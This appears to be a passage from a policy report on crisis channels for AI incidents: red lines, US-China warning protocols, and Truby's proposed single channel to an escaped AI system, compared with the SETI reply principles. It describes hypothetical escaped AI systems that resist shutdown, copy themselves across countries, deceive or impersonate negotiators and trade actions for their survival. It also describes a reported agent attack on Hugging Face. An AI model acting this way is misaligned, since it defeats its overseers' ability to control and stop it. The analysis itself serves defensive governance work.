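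The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves the definition of specific limits to talks between scientists and diplomats, and does not endorse any particular one. Its examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on mass surveillance, and on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The campaign considers such limits feasible because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders.

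It cites the nuclear example as a principle the United States and China have already agreed on. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi less weight, because neither government's restraint depended on the other's and the negotiations concerned only the timing and context of the announcement. Governments probably accept a red line most easily when it forbids something they had no wish to do.

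A year after the launch, two signatories repeated the case in TIME. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), former Irish president Mary Robinson and former chemical weapons inspector-in-chief Ahmet Üzümcü argued that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to start discussing a broader framework, so governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline.

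In a crisis channel, a limit on AI behaviour would mainly serve to trigger a warning. If governments banned the uncontrolled release of hacking agents, a developer that accidentally lost control of some would have broken the ban. Its government would need to send a warning the same day, long before anyone decided whether to punish the company.

### Triolo's proposal for Washington and Beijing

Paul Triolo proposes that a US-China "crisis management mechanism" include red lines, which the two governments would define for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by third parties or non-state actors.

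MacCarthy and Schonander thought in July 2026 that this was more than the next phase of talks could achieve. They preferred "parallel" action, in which technical experts from each country share their methods and neither side makes its safety measures conditional on the other's. The experts might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent came up. Red lines could follow once the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

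The governments have since gone further and agreed to set up an incident channel, but have not published any red lines for it. Most of Triolo's list would restrict armies, spies or developers, and compliance would be hard to check. Rules for the people who run the channel are easier to accept because no country has to give up a weapon or delay a model. Each government could publish the rules its own duty officers follow, which would suit the parallel approach.

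### Five prohibitions for people who run a channel

No AI agreement in force contains the following prohibitions. Some have close precedents in other fields.

| Prohibition | Closest precedent | Force of the precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending knowingly false alerts or posing as another office | The ITU constitution's article on false distress signals | Binding on nearly every state, but limited to certain kinds of signal |
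| Using the channel for blame or spying | The 1907 Hague Regulations, which let a commander stop an envoy under a white flag from gathering information | Binding, but only in war, and does not cover blame |
| Sending an AI-written notice without human approval | No clear treaty precedent; the nearest political commitment is the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear decisions | Not legally binding |
| Attacking the channel | A 2015 UN norm against harming another country's computer emergency response teams | Voluntary |
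| Concealing a known cross-border danger | The nuclear and health notification rules; the Corfu Channel judgment | Binding in their own fields, disputed for AI |

A government would be most tempted to send a false alert as a cover story. If its hackers were caught inside a foreign power grid, for example, it could claim that a company had lost control of some AI agents, and send a list of addresses to block as a sign of good faith. Once the lie came out, few would believe a true notice of the same kind. The protocol should ban false alerts only when they are deliberate, since officers who fear punishment for honest mistakes will wait too long to send a warning. It should not ban all unauthenticated alerts, because a genuine warning may have to go out after the signing equipment has failed. An officer could then send it by any available route, marked as unverified.

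The ban on blame would keep the conversation on the incident, which is hard even in a scheduled meeting. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. But a government with a real grievance would have to raise it elsewhere, such as with the other country's ambassador.

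Spying is harder to define, because a helpful engineer and a spy may ask the same question. "Which version of the control software does your grid run?" would help the sender judge whether its missing agents could get in, but the answer would also help a hacker. Elmgren and Koh would keep intelligence exchange out of the channel. The protocol could also let the recipient decline any question without giving a reason, and forbid the sender from using the answers for anything except the incident. The sender would miss some useful answers as a result.

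A named officer should read and approve every notice before it goes out. Duty officers will want AI to draft notices because it can produce one in two languages within seconds, but the draft may contain a confidently worded mistake, and the drafting tool may run on a network that the agents have entered. Approval takes a few minutes and requires somebody awake at each end. At 3 a.m. it could become a formality, so the officer might have to type the place, the danger and the recommended action herself. Response teams could still exchange lists of hostile addresses automatically, because such lists are not official statements. The presidents' November understanding about humans in military decisions is based on a similar idea, but does not cover warnings.

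A ban on attacking the channel would cover jamming it, stealing its keys and breaking into the duty officers' computers to read their messages. Intelligence agencies would have to give up an attractive target without being able to verify that their rivals had done the same. American and Chinese experts both helped draft the 2015 norm, under which states should also not use their own emergency teams for malicious activity abroad. The same rule would be sensible for AI contact points. An escaped AI system would have no reason to observe either ban, so the channel would still need strong security and a reserve route.

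The ban on concealment conflicts with the voluntary channel that Elmgren and Koh propose, because the ban obliges a government to speak. A narrower ban would be compatible with their design if it let a government decline to answer but forbade it to deny a danger it knows about. If a Chinese officer asked whether the agents in a Shanghai hospital were American, she would get the truth or no answer. But a refusal would soon look like a confession unless the government also sometimes refused to answer when it had nothing to hide. For the most serious cases, such as stolen weights, a duty to warn is still better.

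### Truby's single channel to an escaped system

All these rules concern messages between people, but Truby's single authorised channel is meant for talking to a superintelligent system that has escaped control. Such a system is still hypothetical.

According to the Centre for International Law's summary, Truby reasons that an AI system that has escaped control might seek resources, resist shutdown or protect its own objectives, and might regard people as useful, irrelevant or in the way. It would probably have anticipated how people would respond, because it would have absorbed vast amounts of human knowledge. Truby therefore considers it dangerous for countries and companies to react separately, and wants a single channel to handle both communication and containment.

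Having a single team handle all contact with an escaped AI system, and record every message, would avoid many of the problems that arise when several parties talk to it separately. Suppose a system has copied itself to servers in four countries and writes to its developer, a cloud company and two governments. The cloud company offers to leave one copy running if the system unlocks a hospital's records. One of the governments, unaware of the offer, starts deleting every copy. The system now has good reason to distrust any later promise, even an honest one. It could also tell each party that the others had already given in, or work out from their replies which copies they had found.

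Police forces often handle sieges similarly, with one negotiator doing the talking, but they usually leave command to somebody else. This is a reason to doubt the part of Truby's plan that combines communication and containment. If the person talking to the system could also delay the shutdown, the system would need to persuade only that person. A single channel also gives the system a single target, and if the protocol were public, the system could read it and learn whom to deceive or impersonate. The team should therefore include a second person who reads every message but never replies, and nobody on it should control the servers.

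### Why a complete ban would not work

A strict rule on who may talk to an escaped AI system is hardest to apply to the developer's engineers. Many AI agents take instructions in ordinary language, so typing "stop all tasks" is both a message and an attempt at control. The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*. Averaged over three full days, that is about four a minute. If engineers had needed an hour to get permission from a UN office, the agents could have taken some 240 more actions while they waited.

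Engineers can act this quickly only once they have noticed that something is wrong, and in July OpenAI noticed too late.

A ban on replies by the public would be nearly impossible to enforce. An escaped system could post messages in public, as OpenAI's agents did on the German-language wiki, or write to millions of people directly. Some people would answer out of curiosity or in the hope of making money. The law can realistically bind officials and the staff of AI and cloud companies. Everyone else should get advice, prepared in advance, not to reply but to keep the message and send it to the national contact point.

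Negotiation may also fail because nobody can speak for the other side. In the Hugging Face attack, a promise from one agent might not have bound the hundreds of others. Nor might a promise from one copy of a system bind other copies that had been running separately for a week.

A workable rule would distinguish between commands and offers:

- Engineers at the developer or hosting company may tell the system to stop, pause or report its location. They record every message and promise nothing.
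- Other people who hear from the system pass its messages on without replying.
- Only an authorised team may make or accept an offer, and somebody outside the conversation must approve it first.

The developer's government could appoint the team within hours and hand over to an international team later. Until then, an American official might make promises on behalf of people in countries that had no part in choosing her. This loss of legitimacy is the best argument for agreeing on the international team in advance.

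### What astronomers agreed about replying to aliens

Scientists who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have been working on a similar rule since the 1980s. The first version, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), was a commitment by research institutions and individuals, not by states. The academy's 1995 supplement, the *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, proposed that the UN's outer space committee and other bodies discuss whether to send a message and what to put in it. All interested states could take part, and the aim would be consensus.

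The current text is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026). Its seventh principle is that, after a confirmed detection, researchers should cooperate with consultations held through the UN and other broadly representative bodies, and that "pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent." It does not cover messages people send into space before any detection.

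The academy is a non-governmental organisation (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026). Garrett and colleagues report that its board of trustees has adopted the principles, but this does not make them law. Cooper's *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI, deepfakes and social media?* (2026) points out that the principles have no legal standing to forbid anything.

*SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes how the revision came about. The drafters decided against asking institutions to sign because they wanted the whole research community to regard the principles as its responsibility. The wording on replies changed between drafts. The 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 text, an August 2025 draft had milder wording, and the September draft contained the sentence about sending no reply. The drafters invited more than 350 people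 to comment on the August draft and received 30 responses on its content.

A rule without legal force can still help a scientist refuse a television producer, or a minister who is eager to answer. But 37 years after the first declaration, there is still no procedure for the consultations, and the 2026 text leaves it to a separate agreement. Truby's channel might likewise never be set up if governments agreed that only one team may speak but never chose the team.

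The comparison with a distant civilisation fails because an escaped AI system would leave far less time for consultation. A reply to a civilisation 50 light-years away would take 50 years to arrive, so even a year of consultation would make little difference. An escaped AI system could act on thousands of computers during the first committee meeting. Unlike a distant civilisation, it would also be running on machines that people own and may be able to switch off. Silence towards the system is therefore safe only if engineers continue trying to stop it.

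The SETI principles don't require researchers to disclose their checks until they have confirmed a discovery, but in an AI emergency, governments need a warning while the developer is still checking. Waiting may not keep the matter secret anyway. Michael Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee, told Cooper that news of the first detection of gravitational waves leaked before publication, as did a candidate alien signal that turned out to be radio interference from Earth. A developer that exchanges messages with an escaped system should expect a leak too, so its government should tell other governments about the conversation before the press reports it.
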